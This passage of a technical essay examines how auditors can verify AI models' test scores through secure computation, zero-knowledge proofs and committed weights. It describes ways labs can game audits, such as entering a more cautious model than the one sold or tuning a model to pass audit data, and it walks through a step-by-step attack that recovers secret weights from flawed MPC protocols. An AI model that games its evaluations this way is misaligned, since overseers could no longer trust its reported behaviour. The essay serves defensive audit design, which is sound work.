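The parties post commitments to their inputs on a public board, along with a record of the computation. Anyone can combine these commitments without opening them, for example by turning commitments to 7 and 5 into a commitment to 12.

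When the parties multiply a weight of 7 by a question of 5, the board shows commitments to both numbers and to the triple of 3, 8 and 24. The parties reveal the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 8 = −3 and show that these match the commitments. An outsider then takes the commitment to 24, adds four times the commitment to 8, subtracts three times the commitment to 3 and subtracts 12. The result is a commitment to 24 + 32 − 9 − 12 = 35. If the parties announce 40, they can't open this commitment as 40. The outsider never sees the 7 or the 5, but needs separate evidence that the triple is genuine.

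This would supply the evidence of cheating that the auditor's records lack under a semi-honest protocol. A regulator could then reject the false score without relying on either side's word. But the guarantee covers only correctness, so if all the parties are corrupt, they can still pool their pieces and read everything.

The public check also depends on the commitments. The Pedersen commitment, a common type that people can combine, relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, often on the 256-bit elliptic curves that came under suspicion in December 2026. Someone who could compute these logarithms could commit to 35 and later open the commitment as 40. The hidden numbers would stay secret, because a Pedersen commitment fits every possible value, but the public check would be worthless against a lab that knew of the weakness.

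### What the protection costs

The best evidence on language models comes from *Mosformer*, a 2025 paper by Cheng, Xia and colleagues about a system that runs BERT and GPT-2 on three servers. The system protects the weights and the questions and detects false results as long as at most one server is malicious, though that server can still stop the run. Cheng and colleagues describe it as the first three-server system with this protection that can run such models efficiently.

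Like Sigma, Mosformer uses function secret sharing for the non-linear steps, but without a trusted dealer. Each pair of servers gets its keys from the third server, which might cheat, so the pair checks the keys before using them. Each pair of keys describes a table that should contain a 1 at one secret position and 0 everywhere else. The two servers expand their keys into shares of the whole table and check that it has at most one nonzero entry, that its entries add up to 1, and that the 1 is in the position the third server claimed.

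They use these tables to compare numbers, which is the core of ReLU and softmax. To find out whether 3 is less than 5, they take the binary forms 0011 and 0101 and calculate one number for each bit:

cᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ + 1 + (the number of higher bits in which x and y differ)

This gives 1, 0, 3, 3. The list contains a 0 exactly when the first number is smaller. For 7 and 5, the list is 1, 1, 2, 2. The servers can't look at the list, so they add a secret mask to each entry, reveal the masked entry and look up that position in a table whose 1 is at the position given by the mask. They find the 1 only if the entry was 0, and they hold it only in shares. All three pairs of servers do such comparisons, and a final check with tags catches a server that alters its part.

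To measure the cost of the protection, Cheng and colleagues also ran Mosformer without the checks. The times below are for one input, over a connection of one gigabit per second:

| System | Assumption | BERT-base, 128 tokens | Preparation | GPT-2 base, 64 tokens | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | Two semi-honest parties | 185 s | None reported | 124 s | None reported |
| SHAFT | Two semi-honest parties and a dealer | 171 s | 39 s | 96 s | 20 s |
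| Mosformer without checks | Three semi-honest servers | 20 s | 323 s | 10 s | 160 s |
| Mosformer | Three servers, one may cheat | 59 s | 548 s | 39 s | 274 s |

The most informative comparison is between Mosformer with and without the checks, because nothing else changes. The checks make the run itself three to four times as long. With preparation included, the whole process takes about 1.8 times as long, and the traffic for BERT rises from 42 to 72 GB.

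Cheng and colleagues emphasise that Mosformer runs faster than semi-honest systems once it has prepared its keys. This helps a company that can prepare overnight and has to answer customers quickly. An auditor can wait for each answer and cares more about the total time, including key preparation, which for BERT is 607 seconds with Mosformer and 185 with BumbleBee. BumbleBee also needs no third organisation, but it does not protect against cheating.

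The servers in an audit would probably be in different buildings, since they have to belong to different organisations. Over a connection of 400 megabits per second, Mosformer takes almost 25 minutes per question for BERT, including preparation. BERT has only about 110 million weights, yet a test of 1,000 questions would take about 17 days and 72,000 GB of traffic. Several sets of servers could share the work, but Cheng and colleagues consider running modern large language models under cryptographic protection impractical for now.

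Mosformer also slightly changes the model's score. It saves time by using fewer bits for some steps, and BERT's accuracy on one language-understanding test fell from 90.6% to 89.1%, compared with 90.2% without this shortcut. In an audit with 1,000 questions, the drop to 89.1% would mean about 15 fewer right answers.

Other evidence suggests that computing and communication overhead is the main obstacle. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of many protocols and concluded that high overhead limits the use of secure computation, especially with malicious security. Zhou and colleagues found that most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT. Newer systems are improving quickly. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports running times up to 18.9 times shorter than those of earlier malicious-security frameworks, and up to 103 times less traffic.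 Today, an auditor who needs malicious security can realistically test only a small model or a small part of a large one.

### When the check itself leaks the secret

A protocol with a proof of malicious security can still leak secrets. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (Brüggemann and Schneider, 2026) describes attacks on Trident (2020), Fantastic Four (2021) and Quad (2025), three protocols that were supposed to withstand one malicious server. In all three, a second server confirms each message with a fingerprint. To save time, the protocols combine the fingerprints and check them all together just before releasing the result.

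The attack takes advantage of this delay. In a simplified version of Trident, suppose a cheating server holds the number 98, which is the weight 7 plus three masks, 41, 20 and 30. It knows the 20 and the 30 but not the 41. The attack goes like this:

1. In one multiplication, the cheat sends an honest server a number that is too high by 1.
2. The misled server uses the result in a second multiplication, by the secret weight. The error makes the number it calculates there too low by exactly the missing mask, 41.
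3. The other honest server sends the cheat the correct number for this second multiplication, say 55. The misled server sends the fingerprint of 55 − 41 = 14.
4. The cheat computes the fingerprints of 55, 54, 53 and so on until it finds a match at 14. It now knows that the mask is 41 and the weight is 98 − 20 − 30 − 41 = 7.

The final check fails and the honest servers stop the run, but by then the cheater has learned the weight. For a 16-bit weight, the cheater has to try at most 65,536 values. Values used in the last multiplications are the easiest to attack. In an audit, the last steps compare the model's answers with the correct ones, so the auditor's answer key could be among the easiest secrets to attack.

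If the servers checked every multiplication immediately, the attack would fail at the first step. Trident's security proof implicitly assumes that they do, so it doesn't cover the delayed check that the same paper describes as a way to save time. Later designers adopted the delayed check, and Brüggemann and Schneider found the same gap in the proof of another protocol, SWIFT. SWIFT seems to avoid the main attack only because of an unrelated feature, and one possible reading of its instructions for entering inputs leaves it open to a similar attack.

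The delay broke secrecy, which matters most to the lab, but it did not allow a false score where the protocol stops after a failed check. The first wrong message still makes at least one check fail, so the auditor would not have accepted a result from a run in which one server cheated.

One version of Fantastic Four, designed to finish even if a server cheats, could fail even more badly. When a check fails, the protocol treats the three servers involved as suspects and the fourth as honest. The suspects then give the fourth server their pieces of the data, and it finishes the calculation alone with all the data visible to it. But if checks are delayed, a cheating server can cause a dispute among the three honest ones. The cheating server would then receive all the data and could also announce a false score. Even without this flaw, a lab should be wary of a protocol that may reveal all its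 weights to one server.

The problem affected software that people could download and use:

- MP-SPDZ, which Brüggemann and Schneider call the most popular framework of its kind, included the flawed version of Fantastic Four. They confirmed the attack on it with a working program.
- HPMPC included Fantastic Four and Quad. Its maintainer found that its version of a fourth protocol, Tetrad, was also vulnerable, because of small changes that the proof didn't rule out.
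- ORQ, a system for analysing private data, used Fantastic Four as one of its options.

Brüggemann and Schneider told the maintainers about the attack on 30 January 2026 and published it on 15 March. By then, the maintainers had repaired the software or added warnings.

The proposed repair keeps the delay but hides the fingerprints. The servers compare them inside a small secure computation that reveals only whether all of them match. It must not reveal which comparison failed, because the cheat could use that to learn whether the missing mask is 0. The servers multiply each difference between two fingerprints by a secret random number and add up the results. If all the fingerprints match, the total is 0, and otherwise it is almost certainly nonzero. For Trident, this takes only three extra multiplications, however long the main calculation is. MP-SPDZ now uses a simpler but slower solution,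 which is to check after every round.

In *To Catch a Cheater*, Eli Baum (2026) describes the repair of ORQ and reports a modest overhead that matters less as inputs grow. He concludes that "even seemingly harmless optimizations can break privacy".

*Privacy Leakage in Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Inference* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a different kind of failure, in a three-party system whose designers claimed security against one semi-honest or one malicious party. The claim was wrong for the protocol itself, not just for a faster version of it, because the protocol revealed to the assisting third party whether the input values were positive or negative. In experiments, Wei and colleagues used this leak to recover private images, including photographs of faces.

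Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn a sound protocol into software. MP-SPDZ lists one bug that set every piece of the key for binary calculations to 0. If the key is 0, every tag is 0 too, so a cheat can change any number without guessing. Another bug let one party send data that overflowed the memory reserved for it on the other party's computer. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to take control of a machine, a risk that no proof about the protocol's messages covers. In an audit, this could expose the weights, which are on the lab's machine.

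A malicious-security proof is still valuable despite these cases, because semi-honest protocols have the same kinds of bugs and also allow attacks that the proof would rule out. The 2026 flaws were found because Brüggemann and a colleague had been discussing how to make existing proofs more general and precise. But a proof covers only the protocol it describes, and some designers and programmers changed the protocol afterwards to make it faster. The auditor and the lab should therefore ask someone who did not build the system to compare the proof with the code, especially the timing of the checks. Mosformer also postpones some of its checks, and Brüggemann and Schneider did not examine it. Until someone does, the lab would be safer with a version that checks every round, even if the test takes longer.

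## The case for tying the test to a committed model

A protocol that is secure against malicious parties stops a lab from changing a 35 to a 40 partway through the computation, but it doesn't stop the lab from entering a different model from the one it sells. Suppose the model it sells would refuse 870 of an auditor's 1,000 dangerous requests, and the lab also keeps a more cautious version that would refuse 980 but is too annoying to sell. If the lab enters the cautious version, every tag and proof passes, and the auditor gets a correct score of 0.98 for a model that no customer will use. *Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) points out that secure computation traditionally guarantees that the inputs stay secret and the output is correct, but not that the inputs are genuine.

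The auditor can narrow this gap by asking for a different function. The lab first publishes a commitment C to its weights, made with a random string ρ. The trusted party of the ideal world then computes

f_C((w, ρ), (x, l)) = (λ, s) if Com(w, ρ) = C, and (λ, reject) otherwise

The lab can now get a score for only one set of weights, but it could have committed to the cautious version. To prevent this, the commitment has to follow the model from the test to the customer:

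1. The lab commits to its weights and publishes the commitment under the name of the model it sells.
2. The auditor gets a score that provably comes from the committed weights.
3. When customers use the model, the lab proves that their answers come from the same weights.

A lab that commits to the cautious version has to sell that version, or it can't produce the proofs in step 3.

### Who could certify a model's weights

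In some applications, an authority can sign the inputs. A hospital could sign a patient's blood results, and the patient would then have to prove that the numbers entered into a computation carry the hospital's signature. Checking signatures inside the secure computation is slow. For a table of 5,000 numbers and three parties, Dutta and colleagues measured 33 seconds without the check and 273 seconds with it. In their method, the parties use their shares to prove together, outside the main computation, that the input has a valid signature. This adds only 5.7 seconds and 14.4 kB of traffic.

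The method assumes that most parties are honest, so a lab and an auditor would need a third organisation. The time it adds grows faster than the input, from 18 seconds for 10,000 numbers to 246 seconds for 40,000, and a language model has billions of weights. An authority could avoid this problem by signing the short commitment instead of the weights.

A regulator's signature on a commitment would be harder to interpret, because the hospital measured the blood itself but nobody outside the lab observed the training. The regulator can confirm only that the lab registered the commitment under a certain name on a certain date. That is still useful, because the lab can't then show one commitment to the auditor and another to its customers. If the registered model turns out not to be the one on sale, the regulator can also act on the lab's false statement.

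A lab could in principle prove where its weights came from by showing that it ran a declared training procedure on committed data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, for VGG-11, an image network far smaller than today's language models. Such proofs also assume that the training data has been authenticated, so the auditor would need someone to certify the data instead of the weights.

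For most audits, the right model to test is the one that answers customers. The auditor then needs the lab to prove properties of the weights, but doesn't need anyone to certify the weights themselves.

### How a lab proves an answer without revealing the weights

The lab has to prove that it knows weights w that match the commitment C and satisfy M(w, x) = y. The auditor knows C, the architecture M, the question x and the answer y. The weights and all intermediate values stay secret.

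The proof uses whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, like hours on a clock, so the lab scales and rounds each weight, as in a secure computation. Models normally run in decimal arithmetic, which the proof can't use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that decimal results vary slightly with the software and with how many requests the processor handles at once, and a small difference can change a word of the output and everything after it. The lab therefore proves statements about an integer version of its model.

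The clock also has to be large enough to hold the results of the calculations. On a clock with 101 positions, 10 × 11 is 9, and a lab could exploit this to pass off a wrong calculation. Many systems use clocks with about 2²⁵⁵ positions, far more than the calculations need. Solberg's system, Sable, uses one with about 2³¹ because computers handle small numbers faster, but it has to prove that no calculation goes all the way round.

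Most of the work in a network consists of multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the products. Suppose the lab claims that the following products add up to 73:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Input | 5 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Product | 35 | 6 | 24 | 8 |

The auditor knows the inputs but not the weights. A method called sumcheck lets it check the total by repeatedly halving the problem:

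1. The lab pairs the first column with the third and the second with the fourth, and draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The weights 7 and 4 give 7 − 3t, which is 7 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 1. The weights 2 and 1 give 2 − t, and the inputs give 5 + t and 3 + 5t.
2. The lab multiplies each weight line by its input line, adds the results and sends the auditor q(t) = 41 − t − 8t².
3. The auditor checks that q(0) + q(1) = 41 + 32 = 73. It then picks a random position, say t = 3, and calculates q(3) = −34.
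4. At t = 3, the weight lines have the values −2 and −1, and the input lines have the values 8 and 18. The lab now has to prove that −2 × 8 and −1 × 18 add up to −34, a sum with half as many terms.
5. After one more round, with the random position 4, the lab has to prove only that 2 × 48 = 96.

The auditor can calculate the 48 from the inputs. The 2 is a mixture of all four weights, 6 × 7 − 8 × 2 − 9 × 4 + 12 × 1, and the commitment lets the lab prove that the committed weights give 2. A sum with a million terms takes only about 20 rounds.

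If the lab claims 78 instead of 73, it can't send the true q, because q(0) and q(1) add up to 73. It has to send a different formula, and two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two positions. Unless the auditor picks one of those, the lab has to defend another false claim in the next round. Over both rounds, the chance that the lab's false claim passes is at most 4 in 101. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a clock with about 2²⁵⁵ positions, and the chance that a false claim passes its longest sumcheck is at most 92 in 2²⁵⁵.

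The formulas and the final 2 reveal a little about the weights. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by adding random masks to the formulas and proving the last product without revealing it. Sable leaves out these protections, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. In its current form, Sable suits only models with public weights.

For non-linear steps such as ReLU, the lab proves that every pair of input and output it used appears in a public table, which contains pairs such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5). A random number folds each pair into a single number. If s₁, s₂, … are the folded pairs that the lab used, t₁, t₂, … are the entries of the table and mⱼ is how often the lab used entry tⱼ, then for a random β

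Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

If the lab used the entry 7 twice and the entry 9 once, both sides are 2/(β + 7) + 1/(β + 9). A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that no term on the right can match, so the two sides almost certainly differ. Both sides are sums, so the lab can prove the equation by sumcheck. The auditor has to build the table, because otherwise the lab could replace ReLU with any function.

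The full proof runs backwards through the network. In each layer, the lab reduces a claim about the layer's output to one claim about its input and another about its weights. The last claims are about the question, which the auditor knows, and the committed weights. If the answer is false, the lab must get the auditor to accept a false claim. Liang and colleagues estimate the lab's chance of success at about one in 2¹²⁷, assuming that nobody can compute discrete logarithms on the elliptic curve they use.

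With Pedersen commitments, the weights would stay hidden if the discrete logarithm assumption failed, but the lab could pass off one model as another. The elliptic curve used for these commitments also supports pairings, and an auditor has reason to avoid such curves for now. Sable relies on hash functions instead.

### Proofs for models with hundreds of billions of weights

In 2024, the system zkLLM could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares zkLLM with later systems, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of it on Llama-2-7B. Solberg describes FlashProve, which Anthropic published in 2026.

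| System | Model | Weights | Proving speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 s per pass | 183 kB |
| zkLLM | 13-billion-weight model | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 86 tokens per minute | Not given |
| Attestable (vendor's figures) | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
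| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, 16 billion used per token | 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB |

The speeds are only roughly comparable, because the systems prove different things and ran on different hardware: DeepProve used ordinary processors, and the others each used a single graphics processor, though not all of the same type. Still, FlashProve hides the weights of a model about 30 times as large as the largest that fully encrypted secure computation has run. This is possible because the lab holds all the numbers in readable form. It doesn't have to exchange messages with the auditor for every multiplication, and it can produce the proof after the model has answered.

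Suppose an auditor has 1,000 questions with one-token answers, and the lab pads each question to FlashProve's full length of 1,024 tokens. At 111 tokens per second, one graphics processor would prove all the answers in about two and a half hours and produce about 19 GB of proofs. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token, which is enough for this test. For longer answers, an optional mode checks every token, but by a looser standard.

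Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, at a cost of about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That cost hardly matters for an annual test but adds up quickly for a company that answers millions of customers.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that needs much less computation. The lab commits to a whole calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only a sample of the model's intermediate values and proves that they fit the commitment. But the proof also contains the weights that belong to the sampled values, so a lab that wants to keep its weights secret couldn't use the method often.

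### Committing before the questions arrive

Liang and colleagues designed zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, specifically for audits. It works in this order:

1. The auditor says what it will measure and which results it will accept.
2. The lab fixes the calculation and commits to its weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the lab.
4. The lab runs the committed model on the texts and sends the result with a proof.
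5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the result is in the agreed range.

The lab commits to its weights before it sees the texts, so it can't adapt the weights to the test. The proof also prevents it from using other weights, changing the architecture or reporting a false result. Liang and colleagues prove that even a malicious lab can't get a false result accepted, except with tiny probability.

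The result is usually a loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a given text. For a safety test, the auditor could send dangerous requests followed by refusals, and a low loss on the refusals would mean that the model assigns them a high probability. This takes one pass through the model per text, while generating an answer would take one pass per token. But the probability of a particular refusal doesn't fully show whether the model would refuse.

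For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the lab needs 138 to 206 seconds to commit to the weights, which it does only once. It then needs 41 to 59 seconds to prove the result for a 512-token text. The proof is 17 to 20 MiB, and the auditor checks it in less than half a second. For a model with 13 billion weights, each proof takes 131 seconds, so 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

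Liang and colleagues estimated these times rather than running a complete audit of a real model. They timed the operations separately on made-up data of the right dimensions, added up the results, and interpolated some of the times for larger models. They also found that the same work could take up to 70 times as long when other users shared the processor.

The auditor, unlike the lab, has to be semi-honest. Liang and colleagues assume that it follows the checking procedure and reports the outcome truthfully, though it may try to learn the weights from what it sees. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) makes the same assumption for the secrecy of a similar audit scheme. A dishonest auditor could pick the sumcheck positions to learn as much as possible, instead of at random.

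Many proof systems solve this by calculating the positions from a hash of the lab's own messages, so the auditor doesn't choose them. A regulator can then check the proof too, and the auditor can't lie about the outcome. But a dishonest auditor could still send one carefully chosen text at a time and learn the model's exact loss on each, unless the lab limits the number of results it gives out.

The lab calculates the result itself, so it knows if it has failed and can stop before sending anything. The auditor should therefore insist beforehand that a missing proof counts as a failed test. This rule is easy to justify because the lab needs nothing more from the auditor once it has the texts.

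### Why the proof uses up the test

The lab has to see the test texts to run the model on them. This doesn't spoil the first test, since the lab has already committed to its weights, but the auditor needs new texts for every later audit.

Two-party secure computation keeps the questions hidden, but it is difficult to combine with a proof. The prover in an ordinary zero-knowledge proof knows every number in the calculation, but here the lab knows only its own pieces, so it can't prove in the usual way that the whole calculation is correct.

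Getting both guarantees therefore requires a protocol in which the lab proves it handled its own pieces correctly. Conan, the system by Chen and colleagues, works this way.

### Conan and the attempt to have both

In Conan, the lab first commits to its weights with authentication tags. The auditor holds the whole key, whereas in SPDZ each side holds a piece of it. Suppose the key is 10 and the weight is 7. The auditor also holds a random number, 15, and the lab holds the tag 15 + 10 × 7 = 85. If the lab later wants to use the weight 8, it needs the tag 95, which it can't calculate without the key.

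The lab then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model reaches the accuracy the lab claims on test data that the auditor has chosen and the lab can see. Afterwards, the auditor can ask the model questions that the lab can't see, and the tags ensure that the lab uses the same weights.

Suppose the hidden question is 5, of which the lab holds the piece 17 and the auditor the piece 89, on the clock with 101 positions. To multiply it by the weight 7, they calculate two products:

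- The lab calculates 7 × 17, which is 18 on the clock, and proves that it did so correctly. It can prove this in the usual way because it knows both numbers.
- The two sides calculate 7 × 89, which is 17, using homomorphic encryption. The tags allow the auditor to detect a wrong result.

The two products add up to 35. Neither side sees this total, because each holds only a piece of the second product. For the non-linear steps, the auditor builds the garbled circuits and the lab only evaluates them. This prevents the question theft that Chen and colleagues found in older systems.

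Conan's tests used two small image networks and a simulated long-distance connection of 44 megabytes per second. A two-layer network for recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST collection took 11.44 seconds per image. A seven-layer network for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 took 75.71 seconds per image, so testing it on 1,000 photographs would take about 21 hours.

Over a faster connection, Conan was up to 67 times as fast on these networks as Overdrive, a general protocol of the SPDZ type, and Overdrive needed up to 163 times as much traffic. Conan used one processor thread and Overdrive used eight, so the speed comparison is conservative in that respect. But part of the gain comes from a weaker guarantee for the lab, because Overdrive protects both sides against a malicious opponent, while Conan protects only the auditor against one.

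Conan's design depends on a semi-honest auditor, because the auditor holds the key and builds the circuits. A lab unwilling to risk a malicious auditor would need a protocol that is secure against malicious behavior by either side and also checks the weights against a commitment. Such a protocol would be slower than the ones Conan improves on.

Conan's commitment also convinces only the auditor. The auditor holds the key, and anyone with the key can calculate a valid tag for any weight, so the auditor could forge a commitment to a model the lab never had. Customers and regulators need a public commitment, and the lab would have to prove that its tagged weights match it. Dong and colleagues mention earlier work that turns publicly committed numbers into tagged ones, but they count it among the high-overhead techniques they wanted to avoid.

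Fusion relies on spot checks instead of a commitment. It can run a much larger network, ResNet50, in about 8.7 minutes per image over a long-distance connection. But it tests only whether the lab's model is good enough, so the lab could enter any model that meets that standard. In a safety audit, the lab could enter a cautious version of its model and pass easily.

Chen and colleagues say that Conan could also run language models, since it can handle any calculation. The obstacle is that steps such as exponentials and division need thousands of gates each. For a large language model, an auditor currently must choose between a proof that reveals the questions and a secure computation that takes far longer and usually depends on the lab being honest.

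I would choose the proof when the auditor can easily write new questions and the secure computation when it can't.

### From the tested model to the deployed one

After the test, the lab still has to show that customers get the committed model. The most direct way is to attach a proof to every answer and have the customer's software check that proof against the commitment from the audit. The verifier in *NanoZK* (2026) similarly checks proofs against the model's announced identity.

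Since proving takes dozens of times as long as answering, a lab is more likely to prove only a sample. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the lab commits to its model when deploying it. With every answer, it also sends a commitment to a record of the calculation, which takes up about 1 KB per token. An auditor later picks answers at random, and the lab has to prove that they came from the committed model. If a lab used another model for 5% of its answers, a check of 100 random answers would catch it 99.4% of the time. The lab must not know beforehand which answers the auditor will pick.

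Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) divide the work similarly in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. They consider full zero-knowledge proofs the right tool for audits on demand, and describe sampling as an option for a continuous stream of answers that needs less computation but gives a statistical guarantee instead of a full one.

The proof covers the integer version of the model, while customers usually get the decimal version, and the two can differ noticeably. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's integer version picks the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Sable's integer versions of two newer models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. FlashProve's integer version picks a different token from the original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. A lab could serve the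 integer version to its customers, as Solberg intends, so that the audit and the product use the same model. Otherwise, an honest lab may be unable to prove an answer that its real model gave.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the integer version. The lab commits to the weights exactly as it uses them, along with its hidden instructions to the model and its rule for choosing words. It records the calculation behind each answer, then proves that randomly selected parts are correct to within normal rounding error. Each part starts from the recorded numbers, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

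The drawback is that Song's system tolerates a lot of cheating. By default, it is designed to catch a lab only if at least half of the computation in some category is wrong, or at least half of the words break the rule. A lab that replaces 49% of the words in every answer would pass. If half of a category is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss the errors is one in 2¹⁰⁵. Song asks for this many checks because a lab could secretly repeat the procedure until it got a selection that missed the errors. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth increases the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as long.

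So far, Song has produced full proofs of this kind only for small models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds at a less demanding security setting, and Song has not yet proved that this faster version keeps the weights secret.

The commitment also has to cover more than the weights. FlashProve doesn't check how the lab picks words at random, and it accepts an answer that the lab has cut short. Sable checks both. Song's system covers hidden instructions but not separate filters that block or rewrite answers. The lab would need further commitments to cover those filters.

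Labs also update their models often, and every change to the weights requires a new commitment. An annual audit would cover only one of several versions sold that year. But customers and regulators could tell from the new commitment that the model had changed, which they can't tell from its name. The lab could avoid these proofs by running the model on a chip that attests which program it is running, if customers trust the chip's manufacturer.

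## What a passed test says about behaviour on other inputs

Suppose a lab commits to its weights, proves a score of 0.99 on the auditor's 1,000 questions and later attaches a valid proof to every answer it sells. Customers know that they are using the tested model, but they will ask questions that the auditor never asked. Buchsbaum and colleagues described a model that answers every test question correctly and every other question wrongly. It would pass this audit, and every proof would be valid, including those attached to wrong answers.

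### A certified score of 99% and a real one below 30%

A lab can get close to this extreme with ordinary training. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* reports a model with a certified accuracy of over 99% on audit data that got less than 30% right on fresh data from the same distribution. In the paper's main example, an insurer's model passes an accuracy audit and then saves the insurer money by rejecting valid claims from real customers. In similar experiments, models treated men and women almost equally on the audit data and almost as unequally as possible on other data.

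The lab in these experiments knew some or all of the audit data before it committed to its model. It didn't break any cryptography. It chose its training data with the audit in mind, but it trained the model correctly on that data and could have proved that it did. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reveal the manipulation.

The largest gaps came from decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of tests. The gap was smaller for a neural network trained on employment data, which had 88.8% accuracy on audit data and 69.8% on fresh data. The experiments did not include language models, but the results are consistent with the earlier finding that small language models score higher on MATH after training on copies of it.

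*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* also examines nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and finds six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as described, and the other three are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public test set, an option their designers suggest. Of the three that resist the attack, one makes the lab commit before it sees the test, and the other two check how the model treats real customers. Even these three provide no guarantee about data they haven't checked.

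### Commit, then sample, then prove

The paper's remedy uses the same order as the audit system by Liang and colleagues. The lab commits to its model h, the auditor draws n questions independently and at random from a distribution D, and the lab then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* adds a precise account of what the auditor then knows about other questions from D. Let ℓ(h) be the model's true error rate, the share of all questions from D that it gets wrong, and let ℓ̂(h) be the share it gets wrong in the sample. The account uses three conditions:

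- F, what the auditor would like to know: ℓ(h) ≤ t
- f, what the lab proves: ℓ̂(h) ≤ t + δ
- F̃, what the auditor can conclude: ℓ(h) ≤ t + 2δ

The auditor has to settle for F̃ because a finite sample can't distinguish an error rate of t from one slightly higher.

The security property is called relaxed knowledge soundness. Let p_acc be the chance that a possibly dishonest lab gets the auditor to accept. The protocol has the property with error κ′ if, for every efficient lab, an efficient algorithm called an extractor succeeds with probability

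p_ext ≥ p_acc − κ′

The extractor succeeds if it recovers, from the lab's software, a model that fits the commitment and satisfies F̃. It also succeeds if it finds two different models that fit the same commitment, but a secure commitment makes that practically impossible. A lab that passes with probability well above κ′ must therefore have committed to a model that satisfies F̃.

The theorem says when the protocol has this property. Suppose that for every model h,

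Pr[h fails f, given that F(h) holds] ≤ p_fnr

Pr[h passes f, given that F̃(h) does not hold] ≤ p_fpr

and that the zero-knowledge proof has soundness error κ. Then an honest lab whose model satisfies F passes except with probability p_fnr, and the protocol has relaxed knowledge soundness with error κ + p_fpr. A semi-honest auditor learns nothing about the weights except that the model passed. Strictly, this secrecy result requires p_fnr to be negligible, and the paper suggests a slightly weaker definition for cases where it is merely small.

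The proof of the theorem uses an extractor, which runs the lab's software on one random sample and recovers a model. The extractor then rewinds the software to the moment after the commitment, draws a new sample and recovers a second model. If the two models differ, the extractor has broken the commitment. If they are the same, the lab had fixed its model before the extractor drew the second sample, so a model that violates F̃ passes on that sample with probability at most p_fpr.

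It matters whether the lab commits to its model before or after seeing the test sample. A lab that sees the sample first can build a model that does much better on that sample than on other inputs. For a model that is already fixed, the error rate on almost every large sample is close to the true error rate, so a lab that commits first benefits only if the auditor happens to draw one of the few samples on which its model does unusually well.

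### What 10,000 questions establish

For an error rate, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits both p_fnr and p_fpr to

2·exp(−2nδ²)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and 2·exp(−8) is about 0.00067, or one in 1,500. With n = 40,000 and δ = 0.01, the exponent is again −8. Suppose the auditor wants a model that is wrong at most 5% of the time:

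| Questions | δ | Most wrong answers allowed | What a pass establishes | Chance that a worse model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 113 (11.3%) | Error rate at most 17.6% | At most 0.00067 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 700 (7%) | Error rate at most 9% | At most 0.00067 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 2,400 (6%) | Error rate at most 7% | At most 0.00067 |

The slack of 2δ has two parts. The pass mark is δ above the target so that an honest lab with an unlucky sample doesn't fail. The bound the auditor can conclude is another δ above the pass mark because a dishonest lab might get a lucky sample. Halving the slack takes four times as many questions.

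The inequality holds for any error rate, so it is conservative. A model with a true error rate of 9% would make about 900 mistakes in 10,000 answers, with a standard deviation of about 29. The chance of it making only 700 is far smaller than one in 1,500. An auditor who calculates the exact probabilities can therefore use fewer questions, which saves a lot of computing. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds per text for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 results would take about 15 days on one graphics processor, and proving 40,000 would take two months.

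The calculation covers one attempt. If a lab submits 100 bad models, each with fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as about 6.7%. A certificate should therefore state how many models the lab submitted before one passed.

### Failures too rare to sample

A slack of four percentage points may be much too large for a safety test. If a model should help with at most one dangerous request in 1,000, the slack is 40 times the acceptable rate. The auditor can do better by allowing no failures.

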